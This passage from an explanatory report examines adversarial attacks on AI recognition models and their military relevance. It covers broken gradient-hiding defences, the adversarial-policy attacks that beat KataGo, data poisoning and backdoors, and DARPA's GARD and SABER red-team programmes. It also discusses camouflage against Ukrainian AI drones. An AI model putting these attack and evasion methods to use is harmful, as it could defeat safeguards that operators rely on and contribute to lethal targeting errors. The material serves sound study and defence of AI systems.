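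Masking works well when the patch lies beside the object, like the toaster sticker beside the banana. If the patch is on a truck's roof and the camera is overhead, a mask large enough to cover the patch may also cover most of the truck, leaving the model little to recognise.

### Why do so many defences fail?

Many defences that do well in their inventors' tests fail against attacks designed specifically for them. Gradient hiding is the best-known example. If the operator rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the model, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point. The model looks robust, but a change large enough to push pixels across a rounding boundary still fools it. To find such a change, the attacker only has to compute the gradient as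 if the rounding weren't there, or compute the attack on a stand-in model that doesn't round.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Against defences that changed the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes, the same method that had made the printed turtle work from many angles. In 2022, Bastian still listed gradient hiding as a defence against both white-box and black-box attackers.

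Developers then began to test their defences against attackers who know about them, but these tests were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the developers had tried to tailor their test attacks to each one. Tramèr's team aimed each attack at the defence's particular weak point, and no single method worked on all thirteen.

Standard tests catch the crudest cases. AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench scores, runs four attacks in a row, including one that needs no gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's inventors retested more than 50 defended models, most were over ten percentage points less robust than claimed. In a version of the RobustBench list from around the end of 2020, three published defences score below 0.3% under attack, in practice no better than the undefended model at the bottom.

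But a fixed set of attacks can't replace tests tailored to a defence by an attacker who has studied it. RobustBench's organisers say these tailored tests take a lot of time and can't be standardised, so they restrict which types of model they accept instead. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, likewise complained in its *GARD* programme description that defences tend to work only against particular attacks.

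For an army buying a hardened model, the seller's own robustness score is weak evidence. A red team, a group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, should have the full details of the defence and enough time to design attacks for it. Some warning signs of hidden gradients are easy to check for. They include one-step attacks beating many-step attacks, attacks computed on a stand-in beating attacks computed on the model itself, and accuracy staying above zero even when the attacker is allowed to replace the whole picture.

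### Does a stronger model resist attack better?

The board game Go is a favourable test of the hope that models will become robust simply by getting better at their tasks, because computers play it far better than people and train by playing against an opponent. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them, so an attacker can only make legal moves, not alter pixels.

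In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves, then searches through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The team trained an opposing program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opposing program could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but couldn't read its weights.

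The first opponent tricked KataGo into ending games early, and won 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A handwritten rule blocked that trick, but a new opponent trained against the patched KataGo lured it into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched with ten million visits per move, which makes it far stronger than any human player.

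The opposing program loses to amateur Go players. Wang and colleagues found that human experts can learn its strategy and use it without a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had already been adding positions with ring attacks to the program's training games, including new ones as players found them. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type caused the weakness. Each defence stopped the original attacker almost completely, but new opponents trained against the defended programs beat all three.

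| Defence | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

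The rows come from different opponents, so the table doesn't show how search affects any one attack. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments, compares the same opponent at different amounts of search. The opponent that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. Against the program that went through nine rounds, the opponent that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. More search clearly helps, but it takes more computing time per move.

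Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, but of a different size or with different stones inside. A human player handles these variations just as easily. The defended programs seem to have learned the particular rings from training instead of the general idea. One opponent found a completely different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The computing requirements are more encouraging for the defender. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping any one known attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against the rest. But training the opponent that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target.

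In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had studied the program for months, but the article describes sound territorial play and no trick like the ring. Some analysts had rated KataGo six stones stronger than the best humans, and the match is better evidence about that ordinary strength than about its resistance to trained attacks.

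### What carries over to military models?

The Go results are good evidence that a model's average performance poorly predicts its performance against an attacker. A target-recognition model that finds 99% of vehicles on a test range may still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent can exploit. The results also show that close variants of a captured camouflage pattern may still fool a model retrained against that pattern. Military recognition models are in some ways worse off than KataGo, because their inputs are far more varied and hardening reduces their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental trade-off of that kind in Go.

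However, the attackers in Go had advantages that an army would rarely have. They could play as many games as they liked against an exact, unchanging copy of their target. Their moves also reached KataGo exactly as chosen, whereas mud, haze or an awkward camera angle can distort the images a military model receives. An enemy could get similar access by capturing a drone with working software, or by buying the model if it is sold commercially.

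An attacker without a copy of the model does much worse. The original ring attack won 2.5% of games against the transformer program and none against a version of KataGo that its developer had trained on ring positions. Keeping the enemy from testing attacks on the real model may therefore protect it more than another round of hardening.

### Protecting the system around the model

Keeping weights and training data secret barely protected RAND's ordinary classifier. Secrecy does more for a hardened model, especially if the enemy's substitute model has had only ordinary training. Bastian also recommends limiting how often outsiders can probe a model. For software on a server, the operator can cap the number of queries and look for long runs of nearly identical ones. The operator can't do either on a captured drone, and should assume the enemy will eventually capture any model flown over the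 front.

Spare models help if they fail on different inputs. The operator can hold one back and switch to it when the enemy captures the model in use, or run several and compare their outputs. Either way, the models need different designs and preferably different training data, or an attack on one will transfer to the others. Each model costs money to train and test, and splitting scarce data between them weakens all of them, as it did in RAND's trial.

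Input checks are meant to catch a manipulated picture before the model acts on it. The operator can smooth the picture to remove fine patterns, train a second program to flag pictures unlike the normal ones, or add an "unknown" label for inputs that have changed more than expected. An attacker who knows about a check can look for a pattern that both passes it and fools the model. The "unknown" label is useful only if another sensor or a person then examines the object, since a truck left as "unknown" is as safe as one the detector missed.

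The extra sensors and object tracking that RAND recommended make deception harder, but they add weight, use power, cost money, and delay decisions while evidence accumulates.

The operator protects the training data by recording where each picture came from and who labelled it, then removing everything from any source that turns out to be corrupt. Bastian adds a "golden dataset", a trusted collection the operator uses to test every new version of the model. He also adds "dark launching", in which the new version runs alongside the old one for a while without anyone acting on its output. A difference between the two versions' outputs can reveal poisoned data, but these checks won't reliably find a backdoor.

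They also slow down retraining, which is the natural response to a new paint scheme. The operator has to notice the scheme, collect and label pictures of it, train and test a new model, and then send it to every drone. Skipping the tests saves days but leaves the new model open to sabotage. If the enemy knows that the operator retrains within a week on whatever the drones photograph, it can parade vehicles with misleading markings in front of them. Adversarial training adds to the delay because it takes nine times as much computation, so it may be sensible to send out a quickly retrained ordinary model first and a hardened one later.

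Human reviewers can reject a false alarm, but they usually see only what the model flags, so they don't find vehicles it has missed. To catch those, somebody has to look at pictures the model marked as empty. Suppose a model marks 100,000 pictures a day as empty, and 100 of them contain a hidden vehicle. An analyst who checks 1,000 at random will find one on average, and has a 63% chance of finding at least one. These checks could alert the operator within a day or two that the model is failing, though they would find very few of the hidden vehicles.

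Once the operator knows there is a problem with the model, the unit needs a way to fight without it. Bastian includes an incident response plan among the defences, and a military unit's plan must specify who decides to switch the model off and how the work continues. With the Maven system, 20 people did the work of 2,000. They could not do all of it by hand, so commanders would have to decide beforehand which targets still get attention and how many trained analysts to keep in reserve. Exercises with the model switched off would show how much the remaining staff can handle, but they take time that units also need to learn to use the model.

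## What are armed forces doing to protect and to attack models?

Most of the public record on algorithmic countermeasures is American, because the United States publishes research calls, contract awards and defence laws. The record consists largely of plans and experiments, with little about which protections fielded systems have and almost nothing about attacks on foreign models.

### GARD: open tools for testing defences

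DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. According to DARPA, the programme's researchers aimed to explain why models can be fooled and to build defences against whole categories of attack. They also wanted harder tests, because developers often measured their defences in ways that had little to do with security.

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the programme's testing tools to the public. A developer loads a defended model into Armory, a virtual test platform, and chooses an attack and a scenario. Other researchers can repeat the test or change its conditions. Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that predates GARD. It covers evasion and poisoning, as well as attacks that copy a model or reveal its training data. Google's researchers added a set of defences they knew to be broken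 so that developers could practise finding the flaws.

Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where letting everyone try to break a system has made systems stronger. An attacker can download the same library. Foreign armies probably learned little from the release, since academic papers had already described most such attacks, but it saved them some programming.

In March 2024, Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek called the defences state of the art and said the office could adapt them to military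 needs. He named no drone or weapon that uses them, so the handover does not show that any unit has them.

### SABER: a red team for battlefield vehicles

A year later, DARPA began recruiting for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme that attacks models instead of defending them. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Researchers had mostly tested their attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, and the military had little ability to test the systems it was deploying.

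DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published attack success rates as an upper limit, because most researchers had given themselves the model's weights and full control of its input. On a battlefield, an attacker has to obtain the weights, the camera and vehicle move, and the weather changes. DARPA considers it an open question how close real attacks come to the limit. The question is reasonable because RAND's patches worked in image files but failed over the desert.

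SABER's first manager was Nathaniel Bastian, who had written the Army Cyber Institute's 2022 briefing on resilient AI. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes his complaint that security work had concentrated too heavily on the model itself. His slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight places where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI. The attacker could put a patch in front of the camera, plant misleading objects for the drone to photograph as training data, interfere with the sensor or its data link, break into the image database, alter the model, disrupt its inputs during use, or probe it to learn how it works.

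The red team may use hacking and electronic warfare, but only to make the AI fail. For example, it may steal the model's weights to design a better patch, or alter them so that the vehicle steers wrongly. It is not allowed to take over the steering directly, because that would work just as well on a vehicle without AI.

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, one using a self-driving ground vehicle and one using a drone with rotors. Each consists of four experiments of about a week. The dates in the table assume that the programme's first month was February 2026, when the earliest known contracts began.

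| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Optical camera, possibly a thermal one |
| The red team tries to | Reduce its average speed | Reduce its rate of success |
| Planned site | Seattle | West Point, New York |
| Experiments, if on schedule | June, August and November 2026, February 2027 | March, May, August and November 2027 |

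The ground exercise could fill a gap in RAND's work, which recommended sensor fusion but did not attack a fused system. A bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and DARPA answered in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would have to consider several.

The same bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this. Daigle (2026) explains in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER produced self-driving software that can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors. One company that grew out of RACER, Overland AI, began at the University of Washington in Seattle, a location that fits the bidder's guess but doesn't prove it.

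#### How much do the attackers know?

Under the call for bids, the red team receives no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights in advance. In its later answers to bidders, DARPA said it would also experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. The organisers will apparently vary how much they reveal, and the red team must obtain the rest.

SABER could show whether secrecy protects a real vehicle better than it protected RAND's small image classifier. If its attackers do well with full access to the model but badly without it, guarding the weights and training data is very useful. If they do well either way, the operator has to harden the model or rely on other sensors.

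DARPA will also test attacks that corrupt training data, but it did not guarantee the red team that the vehicle's developers would train on the corrupted data. In its call for bids, DARPA suggests poisoning a model so that it does worse in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges. The operator would then discover the problem only after sending the vehicle somewhere new.

#### How DARPA scores an attack

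The programme rates the red team with a single number:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. $P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower $P$ means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and reflect the priorities of the particular operation. DARPA wants the score to rise above its starting value by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

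Suppose damage has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each. In the first experiment, the attack slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed, with $T = 0.6$ and $C = 0.4$. The denominator is $0.40 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.65$, so the score is about 1.54. To raise the score by 40%, the red team would have to cut the denominator to about 0.46. It could do this by slowing the vehicle to 43% of its normal speed with time and cost unchanged, or by keeping the speed at 80% and cutting the sum of $T$ and $C$ from 1.0 to about 0.26.

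The red team could therefore meet its final target without slowing the vehicle any further. DARPA designed the score to reveal such trade-offs, which matter in war because a weak trick that every truck crew can use may be more useful than a strong one that takes a laboratory a month. But judging how fragile the vehicle is would require seeing $P$ on its own.

#### Contracts, and no published results

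DARPA's contracts with Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems began in February 2026, not in early November 2025 as it had told bidders to expect. Lockheed Martin's is worth $4.7 million, according to the contract listing on BidPulsar. BAE's is worth $3.9 million and covers physical, cyber and electronic attack techniques, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BAE's contract runs until the end of January 2028, and HigherGov lists 51 bids for the work. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

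If the schedule held, the red team had attacked the ground vehicle in three separate weeks by the end of November 2026. No results appear to be public, but that doesn't indicate how the vehicle performed, because everyone at the exercises needs at least a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

GARD's researchers gave away their tools so that everyone's defences would improve, but SABER's researchers work on particular military vehicles, and a list of those vehicles' weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy.

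#### Could SABER's tools be used against an enemy?

The direct product of DARPA's SABER programme is a set of attacks, although *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) presents the programme as a way to give soldiers AI they can trust. DARPA told bidders that the programme "is not interested in defense", though its red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds. When a bidder asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA said this was "certainly within scope".

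DARPA named the organisations it hopes will take over the work, including the Pentagon's office for operational testing and US Cyber Command, which also conducts operations against foreign networks. Bastian's slides describe the goal as a software agent that receives information about an AI system and recommends which attacks to use on it. Such an agent could advise either a tester or an attacker, though it would know far less about a foreign system. These documents show that DARPA considered offensive use, but not that any unit has a working weapon.

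### The US Army's Defend AI, Break AI and Counter AI

In 2024 the US Army announced three initiatives as part of a 500-day plan for adopting AI. Defend AI, announced in June, deals with the risks of buying algorithms from outside companies. Break AI, announced in August, covers testing models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Counter AI, announced the same month, covers hostile interference and enemy AI.

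Defend AI produced the most concrete proposal, a framework that lists about 30 types of risk or attack and about 60 controls against them. The Army asked companies to comment on it that summer. Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, said in Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* that the Army would accept more risk in some uses of AI and demand more controls in others, and that commanders would make the final choice. For example, the Army could accept a weakness in a model used for office work but reject the same model for use in a weapon.

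Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) calls Counter AI "more of a defensive initiative" and quotes Jennifer Swanson, the Army's senior official for software, on keeping the Army's own algorithms secure. But Federal News Network quotes her at the same conference as adding, after she mentioned security, that "it's also about how we counter what the adversary has". Swanson also said that the Army would keep some of its findings secret so that adversaries would not learn how it would counter them.

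According to MeriTalk, Bang returned to the subject that October, saying that the Army needed a counter-AI capability if its enemies were going to use one, and that it was already thinking about "counter-counter AI". Bang asked whether it could give soldiers an advantage of "five seconds, a minute, 10 minutes". This suggests that the Army was thinking more of brief openings, in which a unit moves or fires while the enemy's model fails, than of disabling that model permanently.

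The 500 days, counted from the August announcement, ended around the start of January 2026. The Army planned to apply the lessons to Project Linchpin, through which it would buy and maintain AI models. It expected to fund the project fully in 2026. The Army doesn't appear to have published a final account of the three initiatives or said which of the 60 controls its units use. Publicly, Counter AI therefore remains a stated intention, though the Army may have done more in secret.

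### American rules for securing military AI

Congress has since turned some of these aims into legal duties, mostly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must cover tampering with models, copying them, prompt injection, and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring and require staff training. The Pentagon had to send Congress a review of its existing practices by 31 August 2026.

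The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to create a security framework for its AI suppliers and enforce it through contract rules. The framework must cover poisoned data, theft, tampering and disloyal employees. It protects a model's weights, training data and source code, as well as the software developers use to test whether the model is trustworthy. But the Pentagon must weigh these benefits against how much the framework would slow AI development.

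Neither section's list of threats mentions patches, paint or any other physical disguise, though the lists aren't exhaustive and the Pentagon could add such disguises. Congress wrote these sections mainly as extensions of cybersecurity, but paint can hide a truck from a detector without anyone breaking into a computer system. An operator could follow every rule about passwords, suppliers and stored data and still deploy a detector that misses the truck.

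Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes other sections that bear more directly on testing. One creates a team to set common standards for assessing AI models. Another stops the Pentagon from closing certain red teams without first giving Congress a formal certification. A third bans AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several countries, including China and Russia, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

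The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* requires the agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on defending against counter-AI techniques, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* amends that law to expand the guidance. The NSA states that adversaries are already using and testing tools against American AI, but outsiders can't check this claim.

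On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to use contracts to ensure that no adversary or company can disable, degrade or materially modify the AI they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The requirement therefore addresses the risk that a supplier switches off a model as well as the risk of enemy attack. A strict reading could complicate repairs, because a company that found a backdoor in its own model would need the government's cooperation to install a corrected version.

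The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the policy that Section 1512 required by June, but it does have some specialised rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026 and refers to a separate guide on AI cybersecurity risks. The instruction requires software teams to record which models and important datasets they used, which would help them trace the damage if one turned out to be corrupt. A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal year 2027 proposes a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

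### China: ambitions, worries and purchases

The public record on China consists mainly of military journals, purchase notices and academic papers, which American research institutes have collected and translated. It contains more evidence of what officers want than of what their units have.

Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND explained the theory behind much of this writing in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect modern war to be a contest between systems of sensors, headquarters, weapons and networks. Their planners want to paralyse the enemy's system instead of destroying its forces one by one. They would interrupt the flow of information, strike essential parts such as command posts, break the connections between them, and make the enemy slower to find and attack targets.

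Misleading a recognition model would serve several of these aims at once, because false detections corrupt the enemy's information and checking them takes time. Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare fits easily into this older theory. But an argument in a military newspaper doesn't show that anyone has ordered such attacks or built the means to carry them out.

Chinese authors also worry about their own systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines 59 Chinese-language articles by officers and defence researchers from 2017 to 2022. Their complaints included poor data, inadequate testing and vulnerable networks, and they doubted that AI was reliable enough for commanders to trust. Authors who want research money have a reason to emphasise such problems, and the PLA may have solved some of them since.

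The shortage of data would be hard to solve in peacetime. China last fought a major war in 1979, so the PLA has to train its models largely on exercises, simulations and pictures from other countries' wars. A model trained this way could face a large distribution shift on the first day of a war, even before an enemy tried to mislead it. American forces have more recent combat experience, but little of it was against an opponent with modern sensors and decoys, so they would face some of the same difficulty.

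In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had also built on a foreign model, adapting Meta's Llama into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. It was a research project, and Reuters did not establish that any unit used it. Because anyone can download Llama, an American attacker could rehearse attacks on ChatBIT using the original model. The American ban on DeepSeek reduces the risk that Chinese attackers could do the same against American systems.

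Purchase notices give a better idea of what the PLA is trying to acquire. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found that the PLA was buying systems to track American warships, identify undersea vehicles and deploy electronic countermeasures. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers.

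These contracts are strong evidence that the PLA is buying AI, but weak evidence that it is buying weapons to use against an adversary's AI. For example, an electronic countermeasure may use a model to choose which frequency to jam without affecting any of the adversary's models. The notices available to researchers also leave out secret purchases, where an offensive tool would most likely appear.

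Academic papers provide more direct evidence of research on attack. In *FCA* (2022), a team that included researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science designed a pattern to cover a whole car so that a detector would miss it from many angles and distances. The team computed the pattern in a driving simulator and tested a printed version on a small model car. Like later scale-model tests, this is weak evidence of performance in the field, but it shows that PLA researchers understand the technique and have worked on one of its main weaknesses, which is that the viewpoint changes.

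The decoy exercise at Zhurihe comes closer to operational practice than anything else in the Chinese record, but it isn't evidence that the PLA has a weapon designed specifically to attack algorithms.

### Russia, Britain and other NATO members

Russia's defence ministry created a department for AI in 2022, but little is public about how it protects or attacks models. There is better evidence, from the war in Ukraine, that Russia uses AI in combat. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for targets with AI running on a commercial Nvidia computing module. Some Russian crews paint their trucks to confuse recognition models, but this doesn't show whether the ministry has a wider programme.

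In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which governs how the armed forces develop and use AI. The same month, the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with initial funding of £8.2 million. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ and the defence ministry's own scientists. The funding announcement is not evidence of how well British weapons would withstand an attack on their models.

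In late 2023, British, American and Australian researchers also jointly tested self-driving ground vehicles in South Australia under electronic, laser and satellite-navigation attacks. The trial resembles SABER's ground exercise, but the attacks mainly targeted the vehicles' sensors and signals rather than their models.

In 2023 France's defence procurement agency ran a public contest on attacking models, in which teams tried to work out which data a model had learned from. Such attacks matter to an army whose training images are secret, because they could reveal which foreign equipment it has photographed. The Dutch defence ministry's part in the tests of digital patches on aircraft also suggests official interest in such research.

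NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 that commits members to protecting their AI from interference. The 2024 revision calls for shared facilities to test that AI. In at least one case, NATO has moved faster to field AI than to test it. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. If that version shares models or data sources with the American one, an attacker who finds a weakness in one could try to exploit it in the other.

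## How long does a countermeasure last once the enemy adapts?

The war in Ukraine is the best public example of one army disguising its vehicles from AI while the other responds. In 2026 Ukrainian units began sending cheap drones far behind the front to destroy Russian supply trucks. Many of these drones are Hornets, an American model that reportedly costs about $6,000 and carries software for recognising vehicles. According to RFE/RL, an operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it on its own. One person may therefore be able to supervise several drones.

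In late May, pictures of painted Russian trucks appeared on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one with zebra-like bands and one with leaf-like swirls, covering almost everything down to the tyres. A Russian blogger wrote that the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet drone's guidance, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026).

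### What did experts expect of the stripes?

De Cubber told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector that had not been trained on them. Humphreys agreed but expected any one paint job to work only briefly, because Ukraine would retrain its models, Russia would change the paint, and the cycle would repeat.

Other experts doubted that the paint would help at all. One objection is that a person approves each strike. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that this is always the case. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that the drones can find and attack a target unaided, but that corps policy leaves the decision to the operator. But operators who rely on the software to point out trucks may never look at one that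 it misses. Newdick therefore assumes that the paint is meant to disrupt the drone's search for targets, not its final dive.

Thermal cameras are a more serious problem for painted stripes, because the stripes don't change an engine's heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, added that much depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

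The stripes also make a truck easier for people to spot. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but wouldn't discuss specifics.

### Did they work?

There appears to be no published measurement of how long a countermeasure lasts once the enemy adapts. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said on 3 June that the zebra paint on Russian vehicles would not prevent strikes in any way. Some days later, the Azov officer told The War Zone that Russia had found no effective countermeasure, but his examples were nets and men with shotguns. Ukrainian officers have good reason to belittle the paint,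 though the Russian blogger who reported it also doubted that it would fool modern software.

The strikes continued. A French analyst verified at least 500 on Russian trucks and other transport vehicles between the start of May and mid-June, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (Axe, 2026) reports 630 hits on trucks in August and 770 in September, the highest monthly figure of the year. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source says Ukraine used that many in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

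These totals show that paint did not stop the campaign, but to tell whether striped trucks were safer than plain ones, we would need to know how many of each the drones flew over. Suppose drones fly over 900 plain trucks and 100 striped ones, and hit 95 of the plain trucks and 5 of the striped ones. That is 10.6% of the plain trucks and 5% of the striped ones, so the stripes might help even though the total is high. The comparison would still be unfair if the striped trucks travelled mostly at night or with an escort.

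Russian units soon tried other disguises. Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* describes an army truck in Crimea repainted as a commercial dump truck, with a driver in civilian clothes but military number plates. Blue trucks carrying ammunition became common in June. In August some turned orange, and Petro Andriushchenko, a Ukrainian who monitors the occupied territories, said in TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* that this might be an attempt to confuse AI, an autumn trend or the result of a shortage of blue paint. By November mannequins stood beside mock machine guns along the roads, and UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) notes that no reliable data exist on their effect either.

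Unlike the stripes, the civilian disguise can fool a person as well as a model. It appeared within two weeks of the stripes, which suggests that some Russian units did not trust paint that could fool only a machine. This is weak evidence, however, because different units may have tried different ideas.

### Tyres on bombers, and an older paint scheme

There is somewhat better evidence for the tyres that Russia laid on its parked bombers from about August 2023. Newdick's publication, The War Zone, suggested that they would confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with images of the target. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" and said that they make a plane difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise.

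Moore's remark makes it likely that somebody had tried this on real models. But she gave no figures, and she was speaking generally about AI and data at a think-tank panel. She also did not say that tyres had made a Ukrainian weapon miss a bomber, and a seeker that matches stored images may work differently from a trained detector. The evidence for an effect on models is therefore an official's remark, and any effect on weapons is only inferred.

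Even good records might not settle such a question. In the First World War the British painted ships in sharp geometric patterns, known as dazzle camouflage, to make submarine crews misjudge their course. Fast Company (2026) gives the Admiralty's figures from 1918. Submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%. But of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43% of the dazzle-painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the others. If the same share of attacks led to hits in both groups, the relative risks of sinking are

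$$1.47 \times 0.43 \approx 0.63 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.12 \times 0.54 \approx 0.60$$

so the two differences nearly cancel. American figures look better for the paint, with 78 plain merchant ships sunk and only 18 camouflaged ones, but they mean little without the number of each kind at sea.

### Which step of the response is slowest?

To respond to a new disguise, an operator has to notice that the model is failing, work out why, collect and label examples, retrain the model, and load the new version onto its drones. Nobody seems to have published how long each step takes in Ukraine, but some rough estimates are possible.

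Retraining is probably quick, since an existing detector needs only some further training. Deploying the new model may be quick too, because attack drones are used up and replaced. Ukraine has launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or over 100 a day. If units can install the latest version before launch, the old one should disappear from use within weeks.

Collecting examples takes longer. Humphreys speaks of thousands of images. If drones film 20 striped trucks a day and get ten usefully different views of each, 2,000 images take ten days. The operator can shorten the wait by painting stripes onto computer models of trucks, and Newdick notes that developers can train recognition software rapidly in a digital environment. How well this works depends on how closely the simulated stripes match real ones seen through a drone's camera.

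Noticing that the model has failed can be the slowest step in adapting. People mostly check what the model flags, so when it misses a truck, the operator assumes the road is empty.

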